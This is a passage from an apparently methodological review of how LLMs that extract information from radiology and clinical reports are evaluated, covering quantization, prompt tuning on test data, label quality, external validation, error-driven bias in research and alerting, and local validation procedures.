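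Saukkoriipi and colleagues tested the same models at all three levels.

| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9% | 61.4% | 84.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.8% | 11.2% | 81.3% |

Compression hardly affected Qwen but made the Llama models much less accurate. The two Llama versions that were almost equally accurate at 16 bits were 7.5 points apart at 4 bits, so a version number that seems unimportant can matter when another setting changes.

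Eight bits surprisingly did more harm than four, even though they preserve more detail. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized large language models in biomedical natural language processing*, found the same pattern. On medical exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B was 73.2% accurate at full precision, 55.5% at eight bits and 70.5% at four, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed between 70% and 71%. Both teams compressed their models with the same library, bitsandbytes. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested another method, GPTQ, and found that 8-bit compression was safe and that 4-bit compression reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions by between 0% and 19.7%. The 8-bit failures therefore probably came from using bitsandbytes with certain models, not from the number of bits.

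Zhan and colleagues also compared three compression methods on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. On a document classification task, its F1 was 0.35, 0.40 or 0.52, depending on the method. They noticed that two other models sometimes produced repetitive or nonsensical text at eight-bit precision, so some low scores may reflect unusable output rather than lost medical knowledge.

Grothey and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B fell from 91% at 16 bits to 69% at four bits. However, they also moved the compressed model from a server to a laptop, used different software and turned on forced formatting, any of which could have contributed to the drop.

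In the main experiments by Zhan and colleagues, 4-bit compression did little harm on average, with a mean loss of at most 0.015 on a 0-to-1 scale for each type of task. But readers can't tell in advance whether a particular model will behave like Qwen or like Llama. Of the settings in these experiments, compression is probably the riskiest to omit for a local model, and authors need to name the method and software as well as the number of bits.

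### Three routes for test-data leakage

Leakage can inflate a score even if a paper reports every model setting. It can happen through the model's training data, prompt tuning, or what the developers remember.

A model may have been trained on the test reports if they were available online. Grothey and colleagues published their 579 reports with the correct answers in 2025. The models they tested could not have been trained on that release, but later models could have been, and a high score on those reports might then partly reflect memorization. If a paper gives the model's training cut-off date, readers can rule this out for reports that first appeared after that date.

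*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* tuned its prompt on 100 reports drawn at random from the test set, revising it until the model stopped improving. If those reports also counted towards the final score, that score was probably too high. *RadCoT*, which also looked for errors in radiology reports, avoided this problem by finalizing its prompts before the test.

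Tuning does not always produce a large bias. Murin refined the questionnaire prompt on 150 summaries and then checked it once on 150 new ones. The median kappa between prompts was 0.70 on both sets, so the refinement carried over to new text. This evidence is limited because he measured agreement rather than accuracy and refined the prompt in only two rounds. A team that revises its prompt 50 times against the same labels has far more opportunity to fit the prompt to quirks in those reports.

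It is hard to measure how much a score rises when the person writing the prompt has already seen the test reports, because nobody knows what prompt they would have written otherwise. A simple precaution is to have someone who hasn't seen the reports write the prompt, or to finish it before labelling starts.

### Choosing the best of ten prompts

The inflation from picking the best-scoring prompt is easier to calculate. Suppose a team tests ten prompts on the same 100 reports, and each prompt would be right 90% of the time in the long run.

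- The standard deviation of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points.
- The highest of ten independent scores lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, if the scores follow a normal distribution.
- The expected best score is therefore 90 + 1.54 × 3, or about 94.6%.

An exact calculation, which accounts for scores on 100 reports being whole numbers, gives 94.3%. The winning prompt would still be right on only 90% of new reports.

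Different prompts tend to produce some of the same errors, so the gain from luck is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A larger test set also reduces the gain.

| Correlation between errors | Expected best score, 100 reports | Expected best score, 400 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 94.6% | 92.3% |
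| 0.5 | 93.3% | 91.6% |
| 0.8 | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| 0.95 | 91.0% | 90.5% |

The Finnish results suggest that a realistic correlation is nearly 0.8. Llama-3.1-70B got 78 of the 1,664 questions wrong with the first wording and about 96 with the second, and 38 questions were wrong with only one of the two. At that correlation, the best of ten similar prompts would score about 92% on 100 reports. Prompts that differ more, or ten different models, would probably have less correlated errors, so luck would matter more.

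Testing prompts on new cases can show whether differences between them are real or due to luck. In the study of the students' questionnaires, researchers chose two final prompts on one test set and then evaluated them on 2,258 separate cases.

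## Reference labels and tests at other hospitals

Even with a fixed prompt and fresh test reports, an accuracy figure depends on who labelled the reports and which hospital supplied them. Six LLM studies differ widely on both. Two are already familiar: Le Guellec and colleagues tested Vicuna on French brain MRI reports, and Passweg and colleagues tested five models on Swiss cancer reports. The other four are:

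- Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using GPT-4 for LI-RADS feature extraction and categorization*, used GPT-4 to extract the features that determine a liver lesion's LI-RADS category. Park and colleagues cite this study as an example of good reporting.
- Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Resectability Classification of Pancreatic Cancer CT Reports*, used two open-weight models, which hospitals can download and run themselves, to extract 18 features and classify whether surgeons could remove the tumour.
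- Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, developed software in Berlin that chooses among 150 report templates and fills them in, then tested it in Munich.
- Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested 13 models on RadQA, a set of physicians' questions about reports from MIMIC-III.

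### What the six studies disclose

In both tables, a dash means that the study's abstract does not give the detail.

| Study | Test reports | Who labelled them | Annotator agreement | Separate reports for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 140 fictitious, 72 genuine | – | – | Yes, 20 fictitious |
| Le Guellec and colleagues | 2,398 consecutive | Two trainee radiologists, plus two neuroradiologists for the harder tasks | Kappa 0.96 (abnormal scan), 0.77 (cause of headache) | None described |
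| Lee and colleagues | 100 fictitious, 200 real | Two radiologists | – | Yes, 30 fictitious |
| Passweg and colleagues | 300 random | Two coders, with a senior oncologist to settle disagreements | Kappa 0.77 (metastases), 0.68 (treatment response) | Yes, 100 |
| Puttkammer and colleagues | 914 random for choosing templates, 920 for filling them in | Two radiologists for the choice; five residents corrected the filled templates | None given | Yes, from the Berlin hospital |
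| Sinha and McDonald | 104 from RadQA, with 614 questions | Physicians; 280 questions have two sets of answers | F1 of 0.935 between annotators | Yes, for the worked examples |

| Study | Model | Repeated runs | Test at another hospital | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-4 | – | Unclear | Final LI-RADS category |
| Le Guellec and colleagues | Vicuna 13B, version 1.3 | None described | No | Whether a finding explained the headache |
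| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3-70b-instruct, Gemma-2-27b-it | – | Yes | Final category, more than single features |
| Passweg and colleagues | Five, including gpt-oss:120b | None described | No | Lung and lymph node metastases; stable or progressing cancer |
| Puttkammer and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | None described | Yes, but with no Berlin result to compare | Templates for scans of several body regions; omitted content |
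| Sinha and McDonald | 13, including Claude Opus 5 | One run per prompt | No | Inexact quotations; wrong decisions on whether the report contains an answer |

The Swiss study gives readers the most information for judging its results. Passweg and colleagues drew the reports at random, kept the reports used for prompts separate and registered their main outcomes in advance, so readers can largely rule out hand-picked reports and selective reporting. But readers can't tell whether the results would hold outside the one hospital studied.

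The French study has an unusually large consecutive sample, but Le Guellec and colleagues probably tuned their prompts on the test reports. They added invented examples to each prompt until accuracy stopped rising, which took four to six examples, and they describe no separate reports for this step. Because they had so few versions to choose from, the bias should be small for the task with 2,398 reports. It could be larger for the question of what caused the headache, which they tested on 227 reports.

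Radiologists also selected the reports for each later task. A hospital that ran Vicuna alone would need it to find the headache patients (recall 98.0%), then the abnormal scans (96.0%), and then the findings that explained the headache (88.2%). If the errors at each step were independent, Vicuna would find about 83% of the relevant reports (0.980 × 0.960 × 0.882).

Repeated runs can show whether a model's answers are stable, but they can't make up for a small test set. *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction* compared ten runs of ChatGPT with ten human readers on each of 23 musculoskeletal cases. ChatGPT was 95.7% accurate and the readers 86.5%, but the 460 answers carried as much information as about 81 independent ones. The majority answers from ChatGPT and the readers differed on two cases, and the difference in their accuracy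 was not significant.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators' agreement exceeds the level expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators check 100 reports for a rare finding.

| | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 3 | 3 |
| A: no | 2 | 92 |

- They agree on 3 + 92 = 95 reports, so observed agreement is 95%.
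- A answers "yes" to 6% of reports and B to 5%. By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3% of reports and "no" to 0.94 × 0.95 = 89.3%.
- Chance agreement is therefore 89.6%.
- Kappa is (0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.52.

The annotators agreed on only three of the eight reports that either of them marked positive. Readers could not tell this from a paper that reported only "95% agreement".

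Kappa also depends on how common the finding is. If the same annotators had both said "yes" to 48 reports and "no" to 47, with the same five disagreements, agreement would still be 95% but kappa would be 0.90. Readers therefore need the table of counts, or at least the agreement on positive cases. In the original example, this is 2 × 3 / (6 + 5), or 55%.

Two readers' overall agreement can be much higher than their agreement on positive cases. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists checked reports from two hospitals for errors. At the first hospital, they agreed on 97.9% of reports, but kappa was 0.78 and agreement on positive cases was 79%.

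The two Swiss coders agreed on 96.6% of metastasis items and only 76.2% of treatment responses, but the kappas were fairly close (0.77 and 0.68). These figures imply chance agreement of about 85% for metastases, which were absent at most sites, and 26% for treatment response, which had several possible answers.

A model's score can also depend on which person supplied the labels. *Evaluation of large language models for PI-RADS score extraction* compared two LLMs with human readers who scored the suspicion of prostate cancer from MRI reports. On a measure similar to kappa, the LLMs' agreement was 0.42 to 0.49 with an expert and 0.31 to 0.32 with a less experienced radiologist. Nobody can measure this effect if only one person labels the reports. For example, *Large Language Model-Based Automated Tumor, Node, Metastasis Staging and Resectability Assessment* (Fujisawa, Kurokawa and colleagues,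 2025) scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 101 Japanese reports against a single radiologist's reading.

### When the label is wrong

A wrong label makes a correct answer count as an error. Suppose 1,000 reports each have one yes-or-no field, people have mislabelled 50 of them, and a model gets 20 wrong. The model's true accuracy is 98%, but its measured accuracy depends on how many of its errors are on mislabelled reports.

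| Model's 20 mistakes | Answers marked wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All on correctly labelled reports | 70 | 93.0% |
| Unrelated to the label errors | 68 | 93.2% |
| All on mislabelled reports | 30 | 97.0% |

A perfect model would score only 95%. In the middle row, 49 of the 68 apparent errors are correct answers. The result in the last row could occur if an ambiguous phrase misled the annotators and the model in the same way. A model that repeated all the annotators' mistakes would score 100% while being wrong on 50 reports.

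Labeling errors distort measured performance more when a finding is rare. If 50 of 1,000 reports mention a clot and the annotators miss five of them, software that flags all 50 and no others appears to have five false alarms. Its measured precision is 90% instead of 100%, although 99.5% of the labels are correct.

Senior oncologists reviewed the Swiss cases in which the model disagreed with the reference labels, and they rejected 16 metastasis labels. Each label was yes or no, so the model had been right in all 16 cases. Correcting the labels would raise its accuracy from 97.6% to about 98.2%.

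Reference labels can also bias results in favour of human coders. Under the Swiss procedure, if both coders gave the same answer, it became the label and both were marked correct. If they disagreed, the oncologist usually had to choose one of their answers. Average human accuracy should therefore lie about halfway between the agreement rate and 100%, regardless of what the reports contained.

| Task | Coders' agreement | Halfway to 100% | Published human accuracy |
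|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases | 96.6% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Primary tumour | 91.5% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| No visible tumour | 80.5% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Treatment response | 76.2% | 88.1% | 86.0% |

The small differences probably arose because the oncologist sometimes chose a third answer, and because agreement covers all 400 reports but accuracy covers only the 300 in the test set. The published human accuracy therefore mostly measures how often the coders agreed. It would be fairer to compare how often the model agreed with each coder to how often the coders agreed with each other. For gpt-oss:120b, these rates were similar.

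Software can also supply the labels it is tested against, as in the study by Fink and colleagues. Their combined method kept the rule-based extractor's accepted answers, which were also the labels for those fields, so it was correct on them by definition. It would have scored about 98% even if the LLM had failed on all 769 other fields, so the published accuracy of 99.8% is less impressive than it looks.

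The check of 400 accepted fields could not rule out an extractor error rate as high as 0.75%, or about 300 wrong labels in the full set. The combined method made only about 80 measured errors, so the check was too small to show that the labels were more accurate than the method.

In Munich, the residents produced the reference standard by correcting the model's output, and left 88.7% of 24,638 fields unchanged. This saves time, but any error a resident overlooked counted as a correct answer. Puttkammer and colleagues don't report having two residents correct the same reports, so readers can't estimate how often residents overlooked errors.

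A comparison within the same study suggests that people may be lenient when they see the software's answer first. Residents who reviewed the software's choices of CT template judged 93.1% appropriate. In a random sample to which radiologists had assigned templates themselves, 77.4% of the software's choices were appropriate by comparison with theirs. Leniency may explain only part of this gap, because the residents saw only reports that had received a template and the sampling gave rare templates extra weight.

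### Internal and external results

Only Lee and colleagues give results from two hospitals that readers can compare directly. Both models classified resectability less accurately at the second hospital. Earlier reviewers likewise found that models generally perform worse on external data.

| Measure | Llama, internal | Llama, external | Gemma, internal | Gemma, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96% | 93% | 96% | 93% |
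| Accuracy on the 18 features | 96% | 93% | 96% | 95% |
| Accuracy on resectability | 95% | 83% | 93% | 89% |

If each hospital supplied half of the 200 real reports, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's 12-point fall would run from roughly 3 to 21 points, so the fall is probably not due to chance. Gemma's four-point fall could easily be due to chance. Llama was slightly ahead of Gemma at the first hospital and behind it at the second, although the gap at the second was not significant. A hospital that chose a model from the internal results could have picked the worse one.

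Llama's accuracy on single features fell by three percentage points. With 18 features per report, this raised the average number of mistakes per report from 0.7 to 1.3, and one mistake about a major blood vessel can change the resectability category. Average accuracy across features can therefore fall slightly while accuracy on the result doctors would use falls much more.

Results on the fictitious reports did not predict the fall in accuracy. Llama classified 93% of them correctly, close to its 95% on real reports from the first hospital. Fictitious reports let researchers write prompts without exposing patients' data, but they contain only the variations their writers think of.

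Gu and colleagues call the 72 genuine reports in their liver study an external test, but Yang and colleagues list the study as single-centre. The reports may therefore be external only in that 17 radiologists wrote them in ordinary practice, whereas three radiologists made up the study's other reports. GPT-4 extracted the main features with 92% to 99% accuracy and got the final category right in 85% of reports (95% confidence interval 76% to 93%). A script calculated the category from the features, so wrong features probably caused most of the category errors. If five features were each right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be right in only 86% of reports.

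In Munich, the software chose the best set of templates for 74.4% of reports. The figure was 83.0% for reports on one body region but only 29.7% for those on several. Puttkammer and colleagues give no comparable figures for Berlin, so readers can't tell whether performance fell. The Munich result is still more useful to a third hospital than a Berlin score would be, because it shows how well the software worked after it was moved to another hospital.

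### Why reports differ between hospitals

Radiologists pass their reporting habits on to trainees, and hospitals differ in how they produce the text. *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* describes different reporting styles among 17 neuroradiologists at a single London hospital trust, who often dictated to voice recognition software. Reports from another hospital will contain more wording that the prompt's writer has not seen. The French study is therefore more convincing because 43 people wrote its reports, but they all worked in one department.

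Language can also affect performance. Puttkammer and colleagues suggest that their software would do better in English because Woźnicki and colleagues had better results on English reports than on German ones. This is weak evidence, since Woźnicki's English and German reports also came from different institutions. In Lille, Vicuna performed equally well on the French reports with English and French prompts.

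Case mix depends on which patients a hospital treats and whom it sends for a scan. Among emergency patients scanned for headache, 23% in Lille had a finding that could explain it, compared with 20% at a Finnish hospital and 9% in a meta-analysis of more varied settings. Vicuna's specificity in identifying such findings was only 73%, so its precision would vary considerably with how common they are. In Lille, 60% of the abnormal reports contained a cause, which implies a precision of about 83%. With the same recall and specificity, precision would be about 58% at a hospital where 30% did.

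Templates differ because each department designs them for its own examinations and computer system. The pulmonary embolism reports came from 14 hospitals and 138 authors, but all used one template, so the results are weak evidence of how the rules would perform on others. Even on that template, the rules could not parse at least one field in 14.4% of reports, and they would probably fail far more often on another hospital's template.

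Hospitals also differ in how they divide examinations into reports. In Munich, 36% of the CT reports that the software structured needed two or more templates, often because one report covered several body regions. A hospital that writes a separate report for each region would have fewer of these difficult cases.

### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Vicuna, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are old, and their weaknesses often no longer matter for extracting facts that a report states plainly. The best models in the Swiss and pulmonary embolism studies came close to or exceeded human performance with no extra training. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, the best models also scored close to the level of agreement between human annotators.

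Recent models still have trouble detecting when a report doesn't contain the answer. The physicians who wrote the RadQA questions saw the reason for the scan but not the report, so 154 of the 614 questions have no answer in the text. Sinha and McDonald prompted each model to quote the answer or indicate that there was none. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

| Model | F1 | Answered when there was no answer | Declined when there was one |
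|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.748 | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.738 | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.701 | 16.9% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 26.0% | 13.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had almost the same F1, but Maverick gave nearly twice as many false answers. The newer Claude models did not give fewer false answers than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 5 gave slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance, and it declined fewer questions that it could have answered.

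A worked example of an unanswerable question made the models less likely to answer. Across all 13 models, it removed 73 false answers and added 18, but it also removed 272 answers to questions that could be answered from the reports. About three quarters of those 272 answers had been reasonably good.

On the 280 questions with two sets of human answers, the models' average F1 against one annotator was 0.756, while the annotators scored 0.935 against each other. Some of this gap comes from quoting a few words too many or too few. But the models also scored lower on a measure based on clinical terms (0.625 compared with 0.858), so quotation length can't explain the whole gap.

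These results are limited because all the reports came from one institution and no radiologist checked whether the "false" answers were really false. The questions are probably harder than routine fields, because doctors asked them about each patient's particular problem. Sinha and McDonald did not test whether the models had seen the reports in training. If the models had, their true performance would be even further below the annotators'.

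The Munich residents found unsupported content, meaning content that was not in the report, in only 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. The rates of false answers in the RadQA test were much higher, but that test counted a different kind of error. A false answer there was normally a genuine quotation that did not answer the question. If software put such a quotation in a template, a reviewer might call it misplaced rather than invented.

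Omissions were the main problem in Munich, accounting for 63 of the 100 lowest-scoring reports that a radiologist examined. Puttkammer and colleagues consider omissions easier to manage than inventions because an empty field is visible. But the software writes "not mentioned" both when the radiologist left something out and when the software missed what the radiologist wrote, so users can't tell which happened without rereading the report.

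Extracting information that requires judgement also remains difficult. In the Swiss study, the models' precision for cancer progression was 70% to 78%, compared with 97% for the human coders. Fink and colleagues found that the most common remaining error with their combined method was a definite value for a field that two radiologists had judged impossible to resolve.

Better models will probably reduce all these errors, but they also make good labels more important. Suppose 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong and the model's mistakes are unrelated to them. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, label errors account for about a third of its apparent mistakes. At 98%, they account for nearly three quarters, so a comparison between two such models may depend more on the annotators' mistakes than on the models' mistakes.

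## Using extracted data in research and care

The harm from extraction errors depends on how people use the data. False positives do the most damage when researchers count cases of a rare disease or assemble a cohort of patients to study. Missed findings matter most when a hospital uses the software to alert doctors to overdue scans. Consistent errors are the most dangerous when developers use extracted fields to label scans for training image-reading software, because that software can learn the errors.

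### Counting a disease

The share of reports that software flags includes both true and false positives:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose software with a recall of 90% flags 6.4% of a hospital's reports.

| Specificity | Calculation | True rate |
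|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.054 / 0.89 | 6.1% |
| 98% | 0.044 / 0.88 | 5.0% |
| 96% | 0.024 / 0.86 | 2.8% |

If the developers did not report specificity, the true rate could be anywhere from zero (at a specificity of 93.6%) to 7.1% (at 100%). Recall affects the estimate less. At a specificity of 98%, lowering recall from 90% to 80% raises it only from 5.0% to 5.6%.

A specificity measured on a small test set is of little use for correcting a rate. If the software raised four false alarms in 200 negative reports, its specificity would be 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 95.0% to 99.2%. The corrected rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 6.3%, even if the recall were known exactly.

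*Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with much lower specificity, in which researchers used a small open model, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, to find diseases in the notes of 3,088 patients from a Canadian heart registry. For diabetes, recall was 91%, specificity 86% and precision 71%. These figures imply that about 27% of the patients had diabetes but the model flagged 35%. In a population where 8% had diabetes, a model with the same recall and specificity would flag about 20%.

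Some of those false positives may have been real cases, because the reference standard included diagnosis codes, which can be wrong. In five Canadian hospitals, software that read clinical text identified blood clots more accurately than diagnosis codes did, according to *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care*. Extracted data can therefore be better than the data researchers would otherwise use, even if it contains errors.

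### Comparing groups of patients

Errors that are equally common in every group usually make a real difference look smaller. Suppose 5% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another have a disease, and the software has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 98% at both. It would flag 6.4% of patients at the first hospital and 10.8% at the second, so the second rate would look 1.7 times as high instead of twice as high.

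Unequal errors are worse because they can make equal rates look different. If the true rate were 5% at both hospitals but specificity were 98% at one and 96% at the other, the software would flag 6.4% and 8.3%. A large study would report a convincing but false 30% excess at the second hospital. Correcting both rates with a single average specificity would not remove the false excess.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses an LLM to find side effects of a new antibiotic. Comparing the new drug with an alternative is valid only if the LLM's error rate is the same for both groups of patients. Different LLMs make different errors, so the drug's apparent safety could depend on which model the researcher chose.

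*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) measured how extraction errors affect the results of simulated survival studies. The simulations used the Cox model, a standard way to estimate how patients' characteristics affect the time until an event such as death. When software extracted one yes-or-no characteristic with 76% accuracy, its estimated effect was about half the true size, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value in 3.8% of the simulated studies instead of the expected 95%. The effect of another characteristic, extracted with 84% accuracy, was underestimated by about a third.

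A correction based on 300 patients with both true and extracted values restored the intervals for these two characteristics to about 95% coverage. In simulations with more complicated errors, coverage for yes-or-no characteristics reached only 86% to 88%. The correction assumes that errors do not depend on the patient's outcome once the true characteristics are known. That assumption could fail if, for example, patients who die have longer and messier notes.

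Sondhi also proves that two systems with identical recall, precision and F1 can bias a study by different amounts, because errors in one field may be related to the values of another. Researchers who buy extracted data need to know these relationships, but vendors often supply only sensitivity and specificity. Sondhi therefore asks vendors to publish a table showing how the true value of each field relates to the extracted values of all fields.

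*Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data* repeated several kinds of cancer analysis with machine-extracted data and reached conclusions similar to those from expert chart review. Medical Economics (2025) reports that Flatiron Health, a cancer data company, used an LLM to produce nearly identical estimates of how long patients lived without their cancer progressing.

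Flatiron uses VALID, a framework developed by Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*. It combines accuracy figures for each field with consistency checks and replications of analyses. Sondhi objects that matching an overall survival curve does not show that comparisons adjusted for several patient characteristics are also correct. The replications are good evidence for the analyses that researchers repeated, but weaker evidence for new ones.

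### Alerting staff to missed follow-up

Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago health system with 11 hospitals, has published unusually detailed figures on software it uses routinely. Since December 2020, the software has read radiology reports and notified the ordering doctor when a radiologist recommended follow-up for a finding in the lungs or adrenal glands.

The team began by writing 14 text patterns by hand from a first sample of 200 reports, and the patterns classified all 200 correctly. They performed much worse on a larger set of 10,916 reports, with 74% recall, 82% specificity and 45% precision, which shows how misleading a score on development data can be.

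The hospitals launched with neural networks instead, but suspended the adrenal alerts after two months because they produced too many false positives. The team suspects this happened because it had deliberately added positive reports to the labelled data, which made the test results look too good. But even those results implied that only about 30% of alerts would be right. Only 123 of the 10,916 test reports had an adrenal finding that needed follow-up, so with the published recall of 57% and specificity of 98.5%, the software would have found about 70 of them and raised about 162 false alarms.

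The lung alerts did better. Radiology Business reports that the software flagged 5% of more than 570,000 imaging studies over 13 months, with a precision of 90%. The article does not report recall, which matters more for patients whose findings were missed. If recall was 84.6%, as in the team's own test, the software missed about 4,700 recommendations.

That estimate is shaky because the test results do not match those from live use. At the 90.2% specificity measured in the lung test, the software would have produced more than 50,000 false alarms in 13 months, but it sent only about 28,500 alerts in total. The mix of scans may explain part of the mismatch, since the software flagged a third of plain chest CT reports but only 1% to 2% of chest X-ray reports. Specificity therefore probably depends on how many of each a hospital performs.

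Accurate alerts help only if someone acts on them. Ordering doctors acknowledged only 16.9% of the findings. Northwestern Medicine therefore writes to patients after seven days, and a follow-up team takes over if the doctor has not responded within 21 days. According to its *Deep-Learning Natural Language Processing Tool Identifies Imaging Findings*, the software had processed more than 1.2 million reports by March 2023.

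Parkland Health in Dallas tested an LLM for the same purpose. Its radiologists were supposed to insert a standard phrase when a patient needed follow-up, but often didn't. Morton reports in *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* that Llama 3 70B correctly flagged 513 cases in 10,000 reports, compared with 83 for the standard phrase. The hospital then ran the model for three months on more than 120,000 studies without sending alerts. It flagged 9,600, or about 8%, compared with 1,145 for the phrase. In the earlier test, the model correctly flagged only 5.1% of all reports, so either a larger share of patients needed follow-up in those three months or the model raised many false alarms.

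Two news reports also differ on what the model's headline figure of 97% measures. Morton describes it as balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, while Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* describes it as recall. Morton also gives an overall accuracy of 98.7%, which, combined with a balanced accuracy of 97%, implies a recall of about 95%. At that recall, the model would miss about 27 recommendations in 10,000 reports, compared with 16 at a recall of 97%.

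The balance between misses and false alarms can also change between hospitals. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a test of GPT-4 at detecting critical findings in radiology reports. Recall rose from 86.9% on the internal test to 98.3% on the external one, while precision fell from 90.1% to 82.6%. At the internal test's recall, a hospital would miss about one in eight critical findings.

Assuta Medical Centers in Israel chose to accept more false alarms because a cancer specialist reviews the images of every patient the software flags. *Natural Language Processing-Assisted Incidental Pulmonary Nodule Evaluation Program* (Tamam Shenholz, Hod and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 lung cancer patients from Assuta's programme with 100 referred by community doctors. Of the programme's patients, 48% had stage I cancer, compared with 27% of the referred patients.

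This difference does not measure the software's accuracy. The study included only people with diagnosed lung cancer, so it could not count nodules that the software missed and nobody later found. A programme that looks for unexpected nodules may also bring in patients with earlier disease than ordinary referrals do. Tamam Shenholz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had formally validated the software at another institution.

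### Labelling scans to train image models

Image-reading software learns from thousands of scans, so a few random label errors may do little harm, but a consistent error may do more. If extraction software reads "no interval change" as "no findings", it will label scans of stable tumours as normal, and the image-reading software may learn to ignore such tumours. *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* suggests that this phrase may have caused errors in large public collections of chest X-rays. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* found that label errors undermine evaluation as well as training, so errors in the test set can also hide the problem.

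*Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb from German reports. GPT-4o got 98.6% of 61,488 test labels right. But each report had 25 to 29 labels, and the share of reports with no errors ranged from 71% to 86%.

GPT-4o was much worse at recognising uncertainty, which it detected in only 147 of the 238 test reports that expressed it. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one set of image models with uncertain findings counted as present and another with them counted as absent. The two sets performed about equally well, but only about 0.5% of the training and validation labels were uncertain, so the choice could have made little difference. The team did not train a model on human labels for comparison, so it is unclear how much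 GPT-4o's errors affected the image models' performance.

### How to check software locally

A hospital can measure accuracy on its own reports in six steps.

1. **Define each field.** Write rules and examples for "present", "absent", "uncertain" and "not mentioned". Even a simple-sounding field needs them. *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes earlier work on tracking whether patients had their follow-up imaging, in which human annotators reached an F1 of only 0.853 against each other.
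2. **Fix the software and draw a random sample.** Settle the model, prompt and settings first, then sample from all the reports that the software will process.
3. **Label the reports without seeing the output.** Have two people label at least some of them independently. An existing database is a poor substitute. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, about 7.5% of the routine data that served as the reference did not match the values found on manual review.
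4. **Score every field separately.** Record true and false positives and negatives, and don't rely on an average across fields.
5. **Read the errors and group them by cause.** Ten misses that share one local abbreviation are easy to fix, but ten unrelated misses are not.
6. **Repeat the check after a change.** If the model changes, staff can rerun it on the reports they have already labelled. If radiologists adopt a new template, staff need to label new reports, because the old ones do not contain the new wording.

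*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) followed part of this procedure for a large set of hospital discharge summaries. Three doctors reviewed the results after the developers had fixed the software, and accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.8% across sections. However, the doctors compared each summary with the software's output side by side, which is faster than blind labelling but probably more lenient, as the higher approval rate for CT templates in Munich suggests.

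### How many reports to label

The usual formula for the sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected result and d is the acceptable margin of error. To estimate a recall near 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 reports. All 139 must contain the finding, because recall is calculated only from reports that do.

| Reports with the finding | Random sample needed |
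|---|---|
| 20% | 695 |
| 5% | 2,780 |
| 1% | 13,900 |

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* used the same formula to set a minimum of 171 cases per section, based on an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of error of six percentage points. That sample size is reasonable for measuring overall accuracy, but if a finding occurs in 5% of reports, a random sample of 171 would include only about nine with it. If the software found eight of the nine, the confidence interval for recall would run from about 57% to 98%.

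Staff can save time by checking a larger share of the reports that the software flagged than of the others, but they must then weight the results. For example, if the software flags 640 of 10,000 reports, staff might check half of the flagged reports and a tenth of the rest.

| Software's output | All reports | Checked | Finding present | Finding absent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 640 | 320 | 225 | 95 | 2 |
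| Not flagged | 9,360 | 936 | 5 | 931 | 10 |

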